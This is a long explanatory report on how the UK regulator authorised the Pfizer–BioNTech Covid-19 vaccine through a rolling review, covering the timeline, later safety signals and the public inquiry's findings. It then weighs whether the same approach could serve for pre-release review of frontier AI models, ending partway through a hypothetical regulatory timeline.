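# The MHRA's rolling review of the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine as a model for fast AI oversight

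## How did the MHRA authorise the vaccine so quickly?

The Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine was one of the first against Covid-19. BioNTech, a German biotechnology company, began work on it in late January 2020 and developed it with the American drug maker Pfizer. On 1 December 2020 the United Kingdom became the first country to authorise it. By then the British regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), had spent about two months on a "rolling review", in which its assessors examined the evidence as the companies produced it instead of waiting for a complete application. Some people now cite the episode in arguments about artificial intelligence as proof that a regulator can check a product rigorously without delaying its release. How well it supports that claim depends on what the agency did in those two months and how much of the speed, if any, came from the review.

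### The ordinary route to a licence

The MHRA licenses medicines in the UK and regulates medical devices and blood products for transfusion. It belongs to the health department but operates independently of it. Its chief executive at the time described its procedures to the UK's public inquiry into the pandemic in *Witness Statement of Dame June Munro Raine CBE* (Raine, 2024).

A company first tests a new medicine in the laboratory and in animals, then in people, usually in three phases. The first is a small trial for safety and dose, the second is larger and also looks at the body's response, and phase III measures whether the medicine works in hundreds or thousands of participants. The company then puts all its data into one application for a marketing authorisation, or licence. A team at the MHRA reviews the application, with separate assessors for areas such as clinical results, statistics,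 animal studies and manufacturing quality. If the medicine has a new active ingredient, the agency also takes advice from the Commission on Human Medicines (CHM), a group of independent experts. The assessors consider whether the expected benefits outweigh the risks across the population, and the agency tries to finish within 210 days.

### Reading the evidence in instalments

This route wastes time in an emergency. An animal study that ends in July can go unread until the last trial's results arrive in November. In a rolling review, the company sends each data package as soon as it is ready. Assessors read it, write a report and send back questions, and the company answers while its trials are still running. According to Raine, the agency wanted to finish its inspections and its assessment of the animal studies, manufacturing quality and risk management plan by the time the final trial evidence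 arrived, leaving only the efficacy and safety results to judge.

Pfizer and BioNTech met the MHRA on 25 August 2020 and said they planned to start sending data to the European Union in October. On 10 September the MHRA wrote to ask for every EU filing at the same time as the EU received it. BioNTech agreed, according to the *Corporate Witness Statement of Ruben Rizzi on Behalf of BioNTech UK Limited* (2024), given by one of its regulatory executives. Ben Osborn, who ran Pfizer's UK business in 2020, told the same inquiry that the MHRA began receiving data on 1 October. AFP (2020) reported that Raine had dated the start of the assessment to June, when early trial results appeared. However, the MHRA's *UK medicines regulator gives approval for first UK COVID-19 vaccine* (2020) put the start of the review in October.

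The Commission on Human Medicines' *Minutes of the meeting held on Wednesday 28th October 2020* (2020) show the procedure most clearly. In August, the CHM had set up a working group of outside experts to advise it on the benefits and risks of Covid-19 vaccines, and at the October meeting the group discussed two MHRA reports on the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine. One report covered the animal studies. The members wanted to know where in the body the vaccine went apart from the liver. The company had tracked a stand-in protein instead of the vaccine's own genetic material, using a method whose validation the group had not seen. It had also injected rats in a vein, although people would receive the vaccine in a muscle. The group asked the company to justify both choices and to supply baseline measurements missing from a monkey study.

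The other report covered the first clinical data, which were only interim results from phase I. Members heard that in the third week of November the company expected to have two months of safety data after the second dose for 15,000 people, but antibody measurements for little more than one month. The MHRA asked whether one month of antibody data would be enough for a licence if the company had to supply more later. The group agreed that it could be. This meant the experts had discussed what final evidence they would accept three weeks before the final analysis existed.

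The MHRA sent its questions to BioNTech on 2 November. In *FOI 24/013* (2024), a reply to a freedom-of-information request, the agency said that answers on the clinical points arrived on 20 November and answers on the animal studies on 1 December, the day it authorised the vaccine. It had not classed the questions on animal studies as major objections, and only major objections would normally go back to the CHM. Further data on the quality of two batches arrived on 27 November, according to the MHRA's *FOI 24/019* (2024). The agency therefore only partly met its aim, which is relevant to the later dispute over whether it rushed.

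The MHRA relied partly on other regulators' inspections. Rizzi notes that it did not need to inspect the factories separately because the UK remained in the EU's licensing system until the end of 2020. German and some non-EU authorities had inspected BioNTech's plants. The MHRA said only, in its *Summary of the Public Assessment Report for COVID-19 Vaccine Pfizer/BioNTech*, that it had received assurance of acceptable manufacturing standards at every site. Another CHM working group had already met four times between May and October to design the system for monitoring side effects once vaccination began.

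### The trial and the decision

The decisive result came from one trial, which Pfizer began on 27 July at more than 150 sites in six countries, none of them the UK. The main analysis covered about 43,000 people aged 16 and over, whom the researchers divided equally between the vaccine and a placebo. They counted cases of Covid-19 from seven days after the second dose, among participants with no sign of earlier infection. There were 8 in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group. Since the groups were equal in size, the efficacy follows directly:

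1 − 8/162 = 1 − 0.049 ≈ 0.95

The case rate was about 95% lower in the vaccinated group than in the placebo group. Osborn gives a 95% confidence interval of 90.0% to 97.9%, so even the lower bound was high. On safety, Raine reports that the companies had followed more than 19,000 participants for at least two months after the second dose.

The MHRA saw interim results from this trial on 13 November. Four days later the Department of Health and Social Care (2020) wrote to ask whether the vaccine was suitable for temporary authorisation, but acknowledged that the final trial data had not yet arrived. On 18 November the companies announced their final efficacy analysis, and the MHRA responded in *Pfizer/BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine* (2020) that it looked forward to receiving the full results. On 23 November ministers announced in the UK government's *Government welcomes the MHRA review into Pfizer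 and BioNTech vaccine* (2020) that the regulator had confirmed it had the data it needed, so the final data must have reached the agency between 18 and 23 November.

The clinical assessment report is dated Saturday 28 November, and the working group met the same day. On Monday 30 November the full CHM considered the vaccine and recommended authorisation, and the MHRA sent its recommendation to the licensing minister. The agency later said in *FOI 24/030* (2024) that all major objections had been adequately answered by then. The minister accepted the recommendation on 1 December, and the agency announced the decision on 2 December, which Osborn gives as the date of authorisation.

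The official chronology is misleading because it starts the working group's scrutiny of this vaccine earlier than the minutes support. The agency's public assessment report lists five dates on which the group advised the CHM about the vaccine: 11 September, 8 October, 27 October, 28 November and 30 November. When someone asked for the written advice, the agency replied in *FOI 23/421* (2023) that neither body had discussed the vaccine on the first three dates, though the working group had discussed it on 28 October. The scrutiny was still frequent, as Raine counts seven meetings of the group on this vaccine.

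### Fifty-eight days or eight?

Raine gives about 210 days for an ordinary review and 58 days for this one, but the two figures are measured from different starting points. The 210 days start when the agency receives the final set of data packages. The 58 days are the total review time, including weeks when the trial was still running and there was no efficacy result. Counting back from 1 December, that review began on about 4 October.

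| Starting point | Date in 2020 | Days to authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Companies begin submitting data | 1 October | 61 |
| Start implied by the MHRA's total review time | about 4 October | 58 |
| MHRA sees interim efficacy results | 13 November | 18 |
| Companies announce final efficacy analysis | 18 November | 13 |
| MHRA confirms that it has the trial data it needs | 23 November | 8 |

The right figure to compare with the 210 days is therefore 8 days, or at most 13 if the data arrived on the day of the companies' announcement. These figures are approximate, because some answers and batch data arrived later.

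By a rough calculation, the MHRA saved about 50 days by starting early and another 152 by giving the work priority and staff. If it had opened the file only on 23 November and taken the ordinary 210 days, it would have decided on 21 June 2021. If it had opened the file on that date but taken the same 58 days as it did in practice, it would have decided around 20 January. The early start may have saved less than 50 days, since assessors spent part of the 58 days waiting for data and could have gone faster with a complete file. The saving from working fast would also be smaller if measured against the agency's 150-day procedure, which is available for applications that meet its requirements.

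Rolling review took extra work. Assessors often had to review the same dataset several times as new data packages came in, Raine says, and the agency needed more project management to keep up with the companies. She recommends reserving accelerated rolling reviews for pandemics and other cases of high public health need. Osborn, whose company stood to gain from faster decisions, would like regulators to use rolling review in standard procedures as well.

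### A temporary permission, batch by batch

On 1 December the MHRA temporarily authorised the supply of the vaccine without licensing it. Until the end of 2020, a vaccine of this kind needed an EU licence, which applied automatically in the UK. EU law allowed an exception for emergencies, which Britain had written into Regulation 174 of the Human Medicines Regulations 2012. This regulation lets the licensing authority temporarily permit the supply of an unlicensed medicine in response to the suspected or confirmed spread of a pathogen, a toxin, a chemical agent or nuclear radiation. The manufacturer is normally the applicant, but in this case the health department made the formal request in a letter of 17 November. On 21 December the EU granted a conditional marketing authorisation, a licence for a medicine whose manufacturer is still collecting some of the evidence. The vaccine received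 a standard licence for Great Britain in November 2022.

Ministers had strengthened the emergency route shortly before they needed it. Regulation 174A, in force from 17 October 2020, made clear that the MHRA could attach conditions to a temporary permission and set out the consequences of breaching them. The conditions for this vaccine covered manufacture, safety monitoring, further trials, supply and distribution.

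The permission at first covered only batch EJ0553, and the agency had to approve each later batch separately. A qualified specialist on the manufacturer's side certified that each batch met the specifications. The MHRA's own laboratory, the National Institute for Biological Standards and Control, then tested samples for identity, potency and integrity and reviewed the manufacturer's data. It had certified 99 batches by the end of June 2023.

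Approval by batch also narrowed the question assessors had to answer in November. They noted in the assessment report that some settings for producing the RNA spanned a wide range, but they saw no immediate concern for the batch under review. They accepted the test methods "in the context of a batch specific approval". The manufacturer was still validating its final commercial process, and the conditions of the approval required it to send more data as production grew. The MHRA therefore saved some time by postponing questions about future production and having each delivery checked in a laboratory in the meantime.

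That check could also have delayed the vaccine. The laboratory avoided this by starting talks with the companies in May and June, before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. Setting up such tests typically takes 6 to 12 months, but in one case the staff did it in less than two weeks. They certified a batch on the day of the authorisation, and vaccination began a week later, on 8 December.

### Time saved before the review

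The trials were fast as well as the review. The final phase III analysis was ready less than ten months after BioNTech started work, and much of that speed came from how the companies organised their trials. Pfizer's main study combined all three phases under one design, and the company had the arrangements for each later phase in place before it knew the results of the earlier one. Osborn points out that if the early results had been disappointing, Pfizer might have had to redesign the later phases or write off the money. The MHRA allowed overlapping phases in trials that it supervised, but it did not authorise the trials behind this vaccine, which took place abroad.

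BioNTech also built on existing technology. The vaccine uses messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries the instructions for making a protein, in this case the spike on the surface of the virus. The company had already developed several products with the same RNA formats and similar fatty coatings, which helped it set doses quickly. It had also been working with Pfizer on an influenza vaccine since 2018.

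Pfizer and BioNTech began building up manufacturing at their own risk in March 2020, long before the vaccine was approved. Pfizer's plants in Belgium and Michigan prepared the first batches in anticipation of a favourable decision. The UK signed an agreement for 40 million doses on 12 October but could withdraw if the vaccine was not authorised. If the companies had waited for authorisation before starting production, hardly any doses would have been ready when the MHRA made its decision.

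Practical obstacles could have delayed the vaccine more than a slow regulator. In February 2020, several British contract laboratories told BioNTech that they could not begin its animal safety studies before the summer. Rizzi estimates that their timetable would have delayed the vaccine by at least nine months, which is longer than the 210 days of an ordinary review. BioNTech still got the studies under way in March. Rizzi also describes the virus as relatively simple, a member of a known family with an obvious protein to target, and thinks that a vaccine against a more complex pathogen could have taken considerably longer.

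## Did the speed cost any rigour?

Criticism began on the day of the announcement, 2 December 2020. The European Medicines Agency, which assesses medicines for the European Union, said its longer procedure was more appropriate because it used more evidence and checks. Peter Liese, a German member of the European Parliament, called the British decision problematic and urged EU governments not to copy it. Anthony Fauci, the US government's best-known infectious disease specialist, told Fox News that the British had not examined Pfizer's data as carefully as American regulators would. He also feared that people would refuse a vaccine if they thought officials had checked it superficially. Fauci soon apologised and told the BBC that he had great faith in the UK's scientists and regulators.

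Raine replied that nobody had cut corners. She said the MHRA had overlapped stages of work that normally follow one another and had applied the same standards as regulators elsewhere. That answers most of the criticism, though a slower regulator would have had time to study BioNTech's last replies on the animal studies before deciding. Nothing that emerged later suggests that those replies would have changed the decision.

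### Three regulators and one trial

American and European regulators ruled on the same phase III trial within three weeks of the MHRA.

| | United Kingdom | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision in 2020 | 1 December | 11 December | 21 December |
| Formal request | 17 November | 20 November | about 1 December |
| Legal instrument | Temporary authorisation under Regulation 174 | Emergency use authorisation | Conditional marketing authorisation |
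| Expert committee | Met in private | Met in public on 10 December | Met in private |
| Main conditions | Approval of each batch, further trial and manufacturing data | Safety monitoring and reports of serious harms | More manufacturing data in 2021, final trial report by the end of 2023 |

The American process was the most open. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published its staff's analysis two days before the committee met, and viewers could watch the members question the company and vote 17 to 4 in favour, with one abstention. FDA staff also usually rerun a company's statistics from individual participants' records, whereas British and European assessors rely more on the company's own analyses. Fauci was therefore referring to a real difference. But the FDA reached the same conclusion ten days later after its closer reading, which is probably the best evidence that the MHRA had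 not misread the trial. It is weaker evidence that the trial itself was sound, because a flaw in the data could have misled all three regulators.

The EMA started its own rolling review on 6 October, within days of the MHRA, so rolling review does not explain why the EU decided later. The main difference was that the EU granted a conditional marketing authorisation. This covers every batch, so the EMA had to be satisfied with commercial production in general, while the MHRA could approve and test one delivery at a time. In 2021 the *BMJ* examined documents stolen from the EMA in a cyberattack. They record that in late November its assessors objected that RNA integrity was lower in some commercial batches than in those used in the trial. The EMA also works through a committee with members from every EU country, and the European Commission then issues the licence. The committee had planned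 to finish by 29 December and brought its meeting forward by eight days.

Stephen Evans, a medical statistician who once worked for the MHRA's predecessor, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that the British and European processes did not differ in substance. That seems right for the clinical evidence but too broad for manufacturing. Evans also thought rolling review had probably increased scrutiny, because assessors worked on little else and came to know the data very well.

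Starting a rolling review does not commit a regulator to approval. The EMA started one for Russia's Sputnik V in March 2021 and had still not authorised the vaccine by November 2024, according to *Covid-19 vaccines* (Prieto-Alhambra, Jodicke and colleagues, 2025), an expert report for the inquiry by five Oxford epidemiologists.

### Did Brexit make it possible?

The law in force at the time does not support ministers' claims that Brexit had allowed the UK to decide for itself and move faster than the Europeans. Matt Hancock, then health secretary, said this on 2 December, and Jacob Rees-Mogg, another minister, made a similar claim. Although the UK had left the EU in January 2020, Regulation 174 still rested on the emergency exception in EU law, as Raine pointed out at a press conference on the day Hancock spoke. Evans told the inquiry that any member state could have used the exception. Hungary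 used it to authorise Sputnik V in January 2021, but most other EU governments chose to wait for a joint decision.

Brexit may have helped indirectly. Evans noted that the MHRA's staff no longer did assessments for the EMA, which left almost the whole agency free to concentrate on the pandemic. But Daniel Prieto-Alhambra, the Oxford report's lead author, told the inquiry that losing a formal seat at the EMA might have limited the MHRA's access to some information, although he did not think it much affected how the agency handled any particular side effect.

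### What a trial of this size could detect

The MHRA's judgement on efficacy held up in ordinary use. Prieto-Alhambra and colleagues report that two doses of the Pfizer vaccine cut infections by 80% in a large British infection survey that ran from December 2020 to May 2021. Most later disputes were about harms.

The vaccine group in the Pfizer trial had about 21,500 people. If a harm affects a fraction *p* of those vaccinated, the expected number of cases among *n* people is *np*, and the chance of seeing at least one is roughly 1 − e^(−np). A harm that affects one person in 1,000 would produce about 21 cases in a group this size, but one that affects one in 100,000 would produce 0.2, so the trial would most likely record none. The table applies this formula to three harms that emerged after authorisation, using rates that Prieto-Alhambra and colleagues cite.

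| Harm | Later estimate of its rate | Exposure in the trial | Expected cases | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe allergic reaction, mRNA vaccines | 9 per million doses | 43,000 doses | 0.39 | 32% |
| Heart inflammation, Pfizer | 21 per million people | 21,500 people | 0.46 | 37% |
| Clots with low platelets, AstraZeneca, under-50s | 22 per million doses | 12,000 first doses | 0.26 | 23% |

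Even a single case would have proved little, because people also develop these conditions without a vaccine. Evans told the inquiry that companies do not simply run larger trials because, once a vaccine clearly works, it is unethical to keep recruiting people who may get a placebo. Spending more months on the same files would not have helped either, because these harms appear within minutes or weeks of a dose and the trials had too few participants to detect them.

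### Allergic reactions

By 10 December, two days after vaccinations began, the MHRA had changed the vaccine's product information in response to reports of anaphylaxis, a severe and sometimes fatal allergic reaction. The reports arrived on the first day of the programme. The next day, the MHRA's expert working group met allergy specialists and concluded that the vaccine had probably caused the reactions. The group advised a 15-minute wait after each injection and a ban for people allergic to polyethylene glycol, an ingredient. It also suggested considering a ban for anyone with a previous food or vaccine allergy.

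Some of the initial advice was too cautious. On 22 December the working group reconsidered the exclusion of people with food allergies, and on 31 December the agency reworded its advice to let them be vaccinated. It dropped the 15-minute wait for most people a year later, when the Omicron variant was spreading and the wait was slowing booster doses.

Anaphylaxis is the one harm here that assessors might have anticipated with more careful thought before authorisation. The rate in the table comes from voluntary reports. An American study that followed more than 50,000 vaccinated adults found anaphylaxis in 0.025% of them, almost 30 times the rate in the table. At that rate, the trial should have produced about five cases, but Pfizer had excluded people with a history of severe reactions to vaccines. Assessors could see that exclusion in the protocol and could have recommended a waiting period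 from the first day without any new data.

### The longer gap between doses

Trial participants had their second dose 21 days after the first. At the end of December, the Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation (JCVI), which advises on who should receive vaccines and when, recommended extending the gap to up to 12 weeks so that more people could have a first dose quickly. Its models relied on the fact that people over 80 made up 5% of the population but accounted for 60% of Covid-19 deaths. While doses were scarce, giving many people partial protection would save more lives than giving half as many people fuller protection, provided that one dose worked well and kept working.

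Nobody had tested that second condition for the Pfizer vaccine. The estimate of 89% efficacy after one dose had a confidence interval of 52% to 97% and covered only the short period before the second dose. Critics also worried that partial immunity might encourage resistant variants, and the World Health Organization would accept a gap of no more than six weeks. A longer review of the trial could not have settled the matter, because the data did not exist. Later evidence favoured the JCVI, and Prieto-Alhambra and colleagues call the strategy highly beneficial. Still, British policy went furthest beyond the evidence here, in a decision about how to use the vaccine that was made after the MHRA had authorised it.

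### Heart inflammation

The working group first discussed myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, on 4 February 2021 and found the evidence inconclusive. By early June the MHRA had 34 reports after about 26 million doses of the Pfizer vaccine, and data from the United States and Israel. It added a warning on 25 June.

Young men are at the highest risk of myocarditis, especially after the second dose. An Israeli study found 15 cases per 100,000 males aged 16 to 19. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one such case, a trial would need to vaccinate about 20,000 males of that age, almost as many people as Pfizer vaccinated in its whole trial. Most cases are mild, and infection also causes myocarditis, but the balance of risks is less favourable for young people. One British study estimated 15 extra cases per million people under 40 after a second mRNA dose, against 10 per million after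 a positive Covid-19 test.

The British reports amount to 1.3 cases per million doses, far below the 21 per million people in another Israeli study. Part of the gap must come from the UK's decision to vaccinate older people first. Some is probably under-reporting, since the Yellow Card scheme depends on patients and doctors to report suspected side effects.

### Clots after the AstraZeneca vaccine

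The MHRA authorised the AstraZeneca vaccine on 30 December 2020 by the same temporary route. Its trials had paused twice over a few cases of spinal cord inflammation, which the MHRA and the CHM judged unrelated to the vaccine. The trials showed no sign of the most important harm, a combination of blood clots and low platelet levels.

The working group discussed the first three British cases on 25 February 2021. Denmark and several other countries stopped using the vaccine in March, but the UK carried on. By 1 April the MHRA knew of 62 possible, probable or confirmed cases of clots in the brain with low platelets, 19 of them fatal. On 4 April the CHM advised that the balance of benefit and risk was less favourable for people under 40 and that the authorisation should reflect this. Two days later, after AstraZeneca presented an analysis of worldwide cases that showed no clear age cut-off, the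 commission withdrew that advice. The JCVI recommended an alternative for healthy people under 30 on 7 April and extended this to those under 40 on 7 May, a month after the CHM had dropped the same age threshold.

The MHRA's first estimate, about 4 cases per million doses, also proved too low. Its last published figures were 11 per million for people aged 50 or over and 22 per million for younger people. It had received 445 reports by November 2022, and 18% of the patients had died.

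Prieto-Alhambra and colleagues consider the response appropriate. They note that some European countries gave the vaccine mainly to younger people, who are more prone to these clots, and so noticed the problem sooner. But they say that faster studies and closer work with foreign regulators would have given the MHRA and the JCVI better information earlier. The delay came from monitoring, and a longer review in December would not have shortened it.

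### The inquiry's verdict

The Covid-19 inquiry published its report on vaccines and treatments (Module 4) on 16 April 2026. In *Module 4 Chair's Statement*, Heather Hallett, the retired judge who chairs the inquiry, found that the vaccines had gone through "rigorous trialling and regulatory approval" and that the authorities had identified safety concerns quickly. She wants future pandemic plans to include faster authorisation. The MHRA (2025) had asked her to find that it responded "quickly and adeptly".

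Her expert witnesses supported that view. Evans knew of nothing that other countries had caught and the UK had missed. Prieto-Alhambra and colleagues concluded that the changes to the review had not weakened the system's ability to find and respond to safety problems. Both witnesses disclosed links to AstraZeneca. Evans had volunteered in its vaccine trial, and Prieto-Alhambra had advised the company on safety studies from March to September 2021, through his university and without personal payment. Readers do not have to rely heavily on the witnesses for the conclusion about the review, because anyone can check the arithmetic of trial size and the FDA reached the same decision separately, but the witnesses' praise for the monitoring is more a matter of judgement.

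To improve monitoring, Hallett recommended that regulators have access to up-to-date patient data from across the UK. The MHRA could already use a research database of general practice records with some links to hospital data, but it did not cover the whole country and lacked records of most hospital treatments. The United States, Canada and the EU have standing networks that can run a safety study at short notice, but Prieto-Alhambra and colleagues knew of no British equivalent.

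### How many lives did the vaccines save?

All of the estimates come from models that compare recorded deaths with a hypothetical epidemic without vaccines.

| Area and period | Deaths averted |
|---|---|
| England, to 24 September 2021 | 127,500 |
| England, people aged 60 and over, December 2020 to November 2021 | 157,604 |
| Scotland, people aged 60 and over, December 2020 to November 2021 | 27,656 |
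| England, people aged 25 and over, to March 2023 | 449,241 |
| Scotland, people aged 25 and over, to March 2023 | 25,386 |
| 185 countries and territories, first year of vaccination | 14.4 million |

The two figures Hallett cites cover the period to March 2023. Under other assumptions about immunity and past infection, the English figure ranged from about 301,000 to 502,000. The later Scottish estimate is lower than the earlier one, even though it covers more people and a longer period, which shows how much the estimates depend on the model. The worldwide estimate rises to 19.8 million if the model uses excess deaths instead of recorded Covid-19 deaths.

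These totals cover every Covid-19 vaccine in use, so they measure the benefit of vaccination, not of the MHRA's speed. The UK began vaccinating about three weeks before most of the EU, when doses were scarce. The lives saved by that head start must be a small part of the total, and none of these models estimates them separately.

### Trust, and the people whom the vaccines harmed

Fauci's fear that speed would damage confidence was partly justified. According to Pulse, a magazine for general practitioners, Hallett found that false information online had driven a lack of confidence in the vaccines, and that their rapid development had made this lack of confidence worse. Underlying distrust of governments and health systems left some communities more open to false claims. Uptake was lower in deprived areas and in some ethnic minority communities, where many people worried about safety and side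 effects. Even so, almost 87% of adults in England had had at least one dose by July 2021. Hallett describes the loss of confidence as partly a global problem, and three more weeks of review probably would not have reassured many people.

People injured by the vaccines, and the families of those who died, instead complained to the inquiry that they had been silenced, ignored or treated as vaccine deniers. Garden Court North Chambers' *Covid-19 Inquiry's Module 4 report* describes how YouTube removed a video of the barrister Anna Morris addressing the inquiry on this subject, wrongly labelling it vaccine misinformation. The chambers say that these families had fought for years for the formal acknowledgement of serious injuries and deaths that the inquiry's report finally gave them.

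Some of the groups' medical questions remain open. Prieto-Alhambra and colleagues searched for studies of dozens of conditions the groups had raised and found research of reasonable quality on only 14. They asked the MHRA to consider further work on ten, including seizures, tinnitus and shingles, and stressed that a lack of published studies does not rule out a link.

Hallett also found that the Vaccine Damage Payment Scheme gives too little support. It pays a single sum of £120,000, which she considered too low, and only to people whom a vaccine has left at least 60% disabled. Someone with a serious injury just below that threshold receives nothing. Newswav's *Covid inquiry* quotes her call for urgent reform of the threshold, possibly with graduated payments. On 9 June 2026 the health minister, Hodgson, told Parliament that the government was still considering the recommendations (*Vaccine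 Damage Payment Scheme*, 2026).

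## What is the argument for AI, and what would a rolling review of an AI model look like?

The argument for applying the vaccine review to AI is that a public authority can check a powerful new system thoroughly with little delay if assessors start reading the evidence early. British officials and advisers have made most of the points in this argument. They praise the vaccine review and want quicker rules for AI, but the most prominent of them do not give the first as a reason for the second, so readers have to piece the full argument together.

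### Who draws on the vaccine case?

Lawrence Tallon, who succeeded Raine as head of the MHRA in 2025, comes closest to making this argument. In evidence to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee on 30 June 2026, published as *Innovation in the NHS* (2026), he called the pandemic in many ways the agency's finest hour. He said Covid had shown that medicines could get through trials and licensing faster than usual, and "that will be true even more so with AI". He was talking about how long it takes to develop medicines, not about regulating AI. When a peer asked him how the agency deals with AI software, he did not mention the vaccine.

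He also kept the subjects apart in a speech in Los Angeles five days earlier, the MHRA's *How global trends in science, technology and geo-politics are reshaping healthcare regulation* (2026). He praised the vaccine's approval, then turned to AI in healthcare and asked for "hurdles not a high jump", meaning repeated checks, many of them after release, instead of one very strict test before entry. The vaccine, by contrast, had to meet a high standard before the public could have it.

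David Willetts, a former science minister, chairs the Regulatory Innovation Office, which the government created to remove regulatory obstacles to new technology. In *Promoting growth through regulatory reform*, Willetts (2026) draws the general lesson from the vaccine that regulators can weigh wider benefits and risks and still "move very fast". He does not apply the example to AI in healthcare, although that is one of his office's four priorities. He also wants regulators to assess products at the same time instead of one after another. His example is a drone company that had permission to fly over fields but seemed to need a second approval to drop slug pellets on them. The second regulator eventually confirmed that no further assessment was necessary, so the time saved came from dropping a check rather than running two at once.

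Raine attributed the speed of the vaccine review to overlapping its stages, whereas Willetts thinks the key was a change in attitude to risk, because regulators had to consider the danger of the epidemic as well as that of the vaccine. If Raine is right, a regulator could use the same method for almost any product, but if Willetts is right, anyone who wants the same speed for AI must first show that waiting would do comparable harm. Raine's account fits the clinical assessment better, since other regulators reached the same conclusion, while Willetts's better fits the legal route, which the law reserves for public health threats.

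In 2021, three Conservative MPs who advised the prime minister on regulation after Brexit had already asked for pandemic practices to become normal in clinical trials. They discussed AI separately, as a kind of medical device for which the MHRA should set standards.

### The argument in full

With the missing links filled in, the argument has four premises:

1. The MHRA reviewed the vaccine rigorously and decided within about two weeks of the final trial results.
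2. It could do so because assessors had already read most of the other evidence and the agency had given the work priority.
3. AI developers also produce safety evidence in stages, much of it before a model is finished.
4. A regulator could obtain that evidence, understand it and recognise when a model is safe enough.

The conclusion is that a rigorous review need not delay an AI model by much. The vaccine's history supports the premises about the MHRA, although the priority and staffing given to the review probably saved more time than the early start. It doesn't show whether evidence about AI models arrives in a usable form or whether anyone knows how to judge it. Critics of the comparison focus on the second question.

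The idea that fast regulation works can also lead to three different policies: leaving AI to existing regulators, relaxing rules under supervision, or requiring tests before release.

### Are existing regulators fast enough?

Tallon has some evidence that they can be. The MHRA has cut its average time for approving clinical trials from 91 days to 41. Since April 2026 it has also offered to license a medicine while NICE assesses whether it is value for money for the NHS. This is a smaller, routine version of the overlapping the agency used in 2020, and Tallon expects it to bring approvals forward by three to six months.

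His evidence also shows that work unrelated to Covid piled up during the pandemic effort, just as Brexit ended the sharing of assessments with Europe and the government cut the agency's budget. Approvals of trials and new products fell behind. The staff shrank to about 1,075 at its lowest and has since grown to about 1,600. A regulator can evidently hurry one product by moving staff from others, but that would not work for a steady stream of AI models.

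The MHRA licenses medicines, but it does not itself approve medical devices, including AI software. Private companies known as approved bodies assess those, and most AI tools in British hospitals carry a European safety mark. Tallon wants his agency to be able to approve devices, and says the government plans to legislate.

### Should rules be relaxed under supervision?

The government's main proposal for speeding up AI takes this route. In October 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) asked for views on an economy-wide regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which companies could use AI products that current rules obstruct. According to DSIT's *AI Growth Lab* (2025), companies would receive temporary exemptions, licences would set safeguards for each product, and supervisors could stop a pilot at any point. After a successful pilot, ministers could make the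 change permanent, subject to parliamentary scrutiny. The UK Government's *Regulation Action Plan Progress Report* (2026) says a planned Regulating for Growth Bill would provide the necessary powers. The UK Government's *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026), guidance published the same month, confirms that these powers would include temporarily setting legislation aside.

Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, promised in the UK Government's *New blueprint for AI regulation could speed up planning approvals* that the plan "isn't about cutting corners". Raine had defended the vaccine review in nearly the same terms, but neither Kendall's announcement nor the DSIT proposal mentions the vaccine or Covid. DSIT instead cites a finding from finance that companies in the Financial Conduct Authority's sandbox reached the market 40% faster than through standard authorisation. The regulator chose those companies,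 so they may have been better prepared than the rest.

The vaccine case would only partly support the Growth Lab's argument. The MHRA used a legal exception, attached conditions and checked each batch, which resembles a sandbox. However, it had the trial results before it allowed the vaccine into general use, whereas a sandbox lets a product into real use to find out how well it works.

DSIT intends to stop the lab from relaxing some rules, including safety provisions, consumer protections and workers' rights, but one of its own examples shows that safety provisions may be hard to identify. British law requires a registered professional to justify each medical X-ray or CT scan and take responsibility for interpreting it. The lab might let an AI system interpret scans alone, but this requirement is part of regulations that protect patients from unnecessary radiation. Ministers would therefore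 have to say which parts of a safety law count as safety provisions.

In March 2026, the Liberal Democrat peer Earl Russell asked whether safety obligations would be permanently off limits, and the minister, Baroness Lloyd, replied that the lab would have safeguards built in (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* describes a comparable American bill as a mechanism for broad federal deregulation under the guise of promoting innovation.

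### Would compulsory testing cost much time?

The vaccine is most relevant to AI regulation as an example of compulsory authorisation that still came quickly. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie argues that Britain should require tests of the most powerful models before release, but does not use the vaccine as a precedent. Most leading AI companies have already promised the UK government to run such tests and report on them, and Ritchie wants a regulator to enforce that promise. The UK's AI Security Institute examines models for dangerous abilities, but it cannot compel a company to cooperate or to act on the institute's findings.

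Apart from the argument about speed, Ritchie gives a good reason to think compulsory testing could reduce the total amount of regulation. Only the developer can make a model resist misuse, so a regulator can either require this once, of the developer, or thousands of times, of businesses that use the model but cannot change it. Ritchie does not estimate how long the tests would delay a release.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped found modern neural networks, went further in October 2026 and called for AI to go through approval as drugs do. He accepts the heavy burden of proof this involves. Hinton and the MHRA's admirers could support the same law while expecting opposite results from it. A rolling review shortens the time a regulator takes to read the proof, but someone still has to produce it. Pfizer and BioNTech could do that with one large trial. If developers cannot yet show that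 a model is safe, a strict approval rule would keep it off the market however quickly assessors worked.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer spends four months training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, and then two months on post-training to shape the model's behaviour and add safeguards. The regulator must approve the model before release. The durations in this table are invented.

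| Work for the regulator | Days needed | When it can start | What must wait for the finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security against theft of the model | 30 | Before training | A check that nothing has changed |
| Training records | 25 | During training | The last instalment |
| Plans for safeguards and monitoring | 20 | During training | Confirmation that the safeguards are in place |
| Designing tests and trying them on intermediate versions | 40 | Once an early version works | Nothing |
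| Testing the finished model | 15 | After post-training | Everything |
| Last questions and decision | 5 | After the final tests | Everything |

Assessors would review security first, because a thief could copy the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) as soon as they are worth having. The developer would explain who can access the weights and how it would detect a theft, and inspectors would visit during training. Every few weeks, the developer would also send records of the data it used, the behaviour that training rewarded and anything that went wrong. Assessors would reply with questions, as the MHRA did about BioNTech's animal studies.

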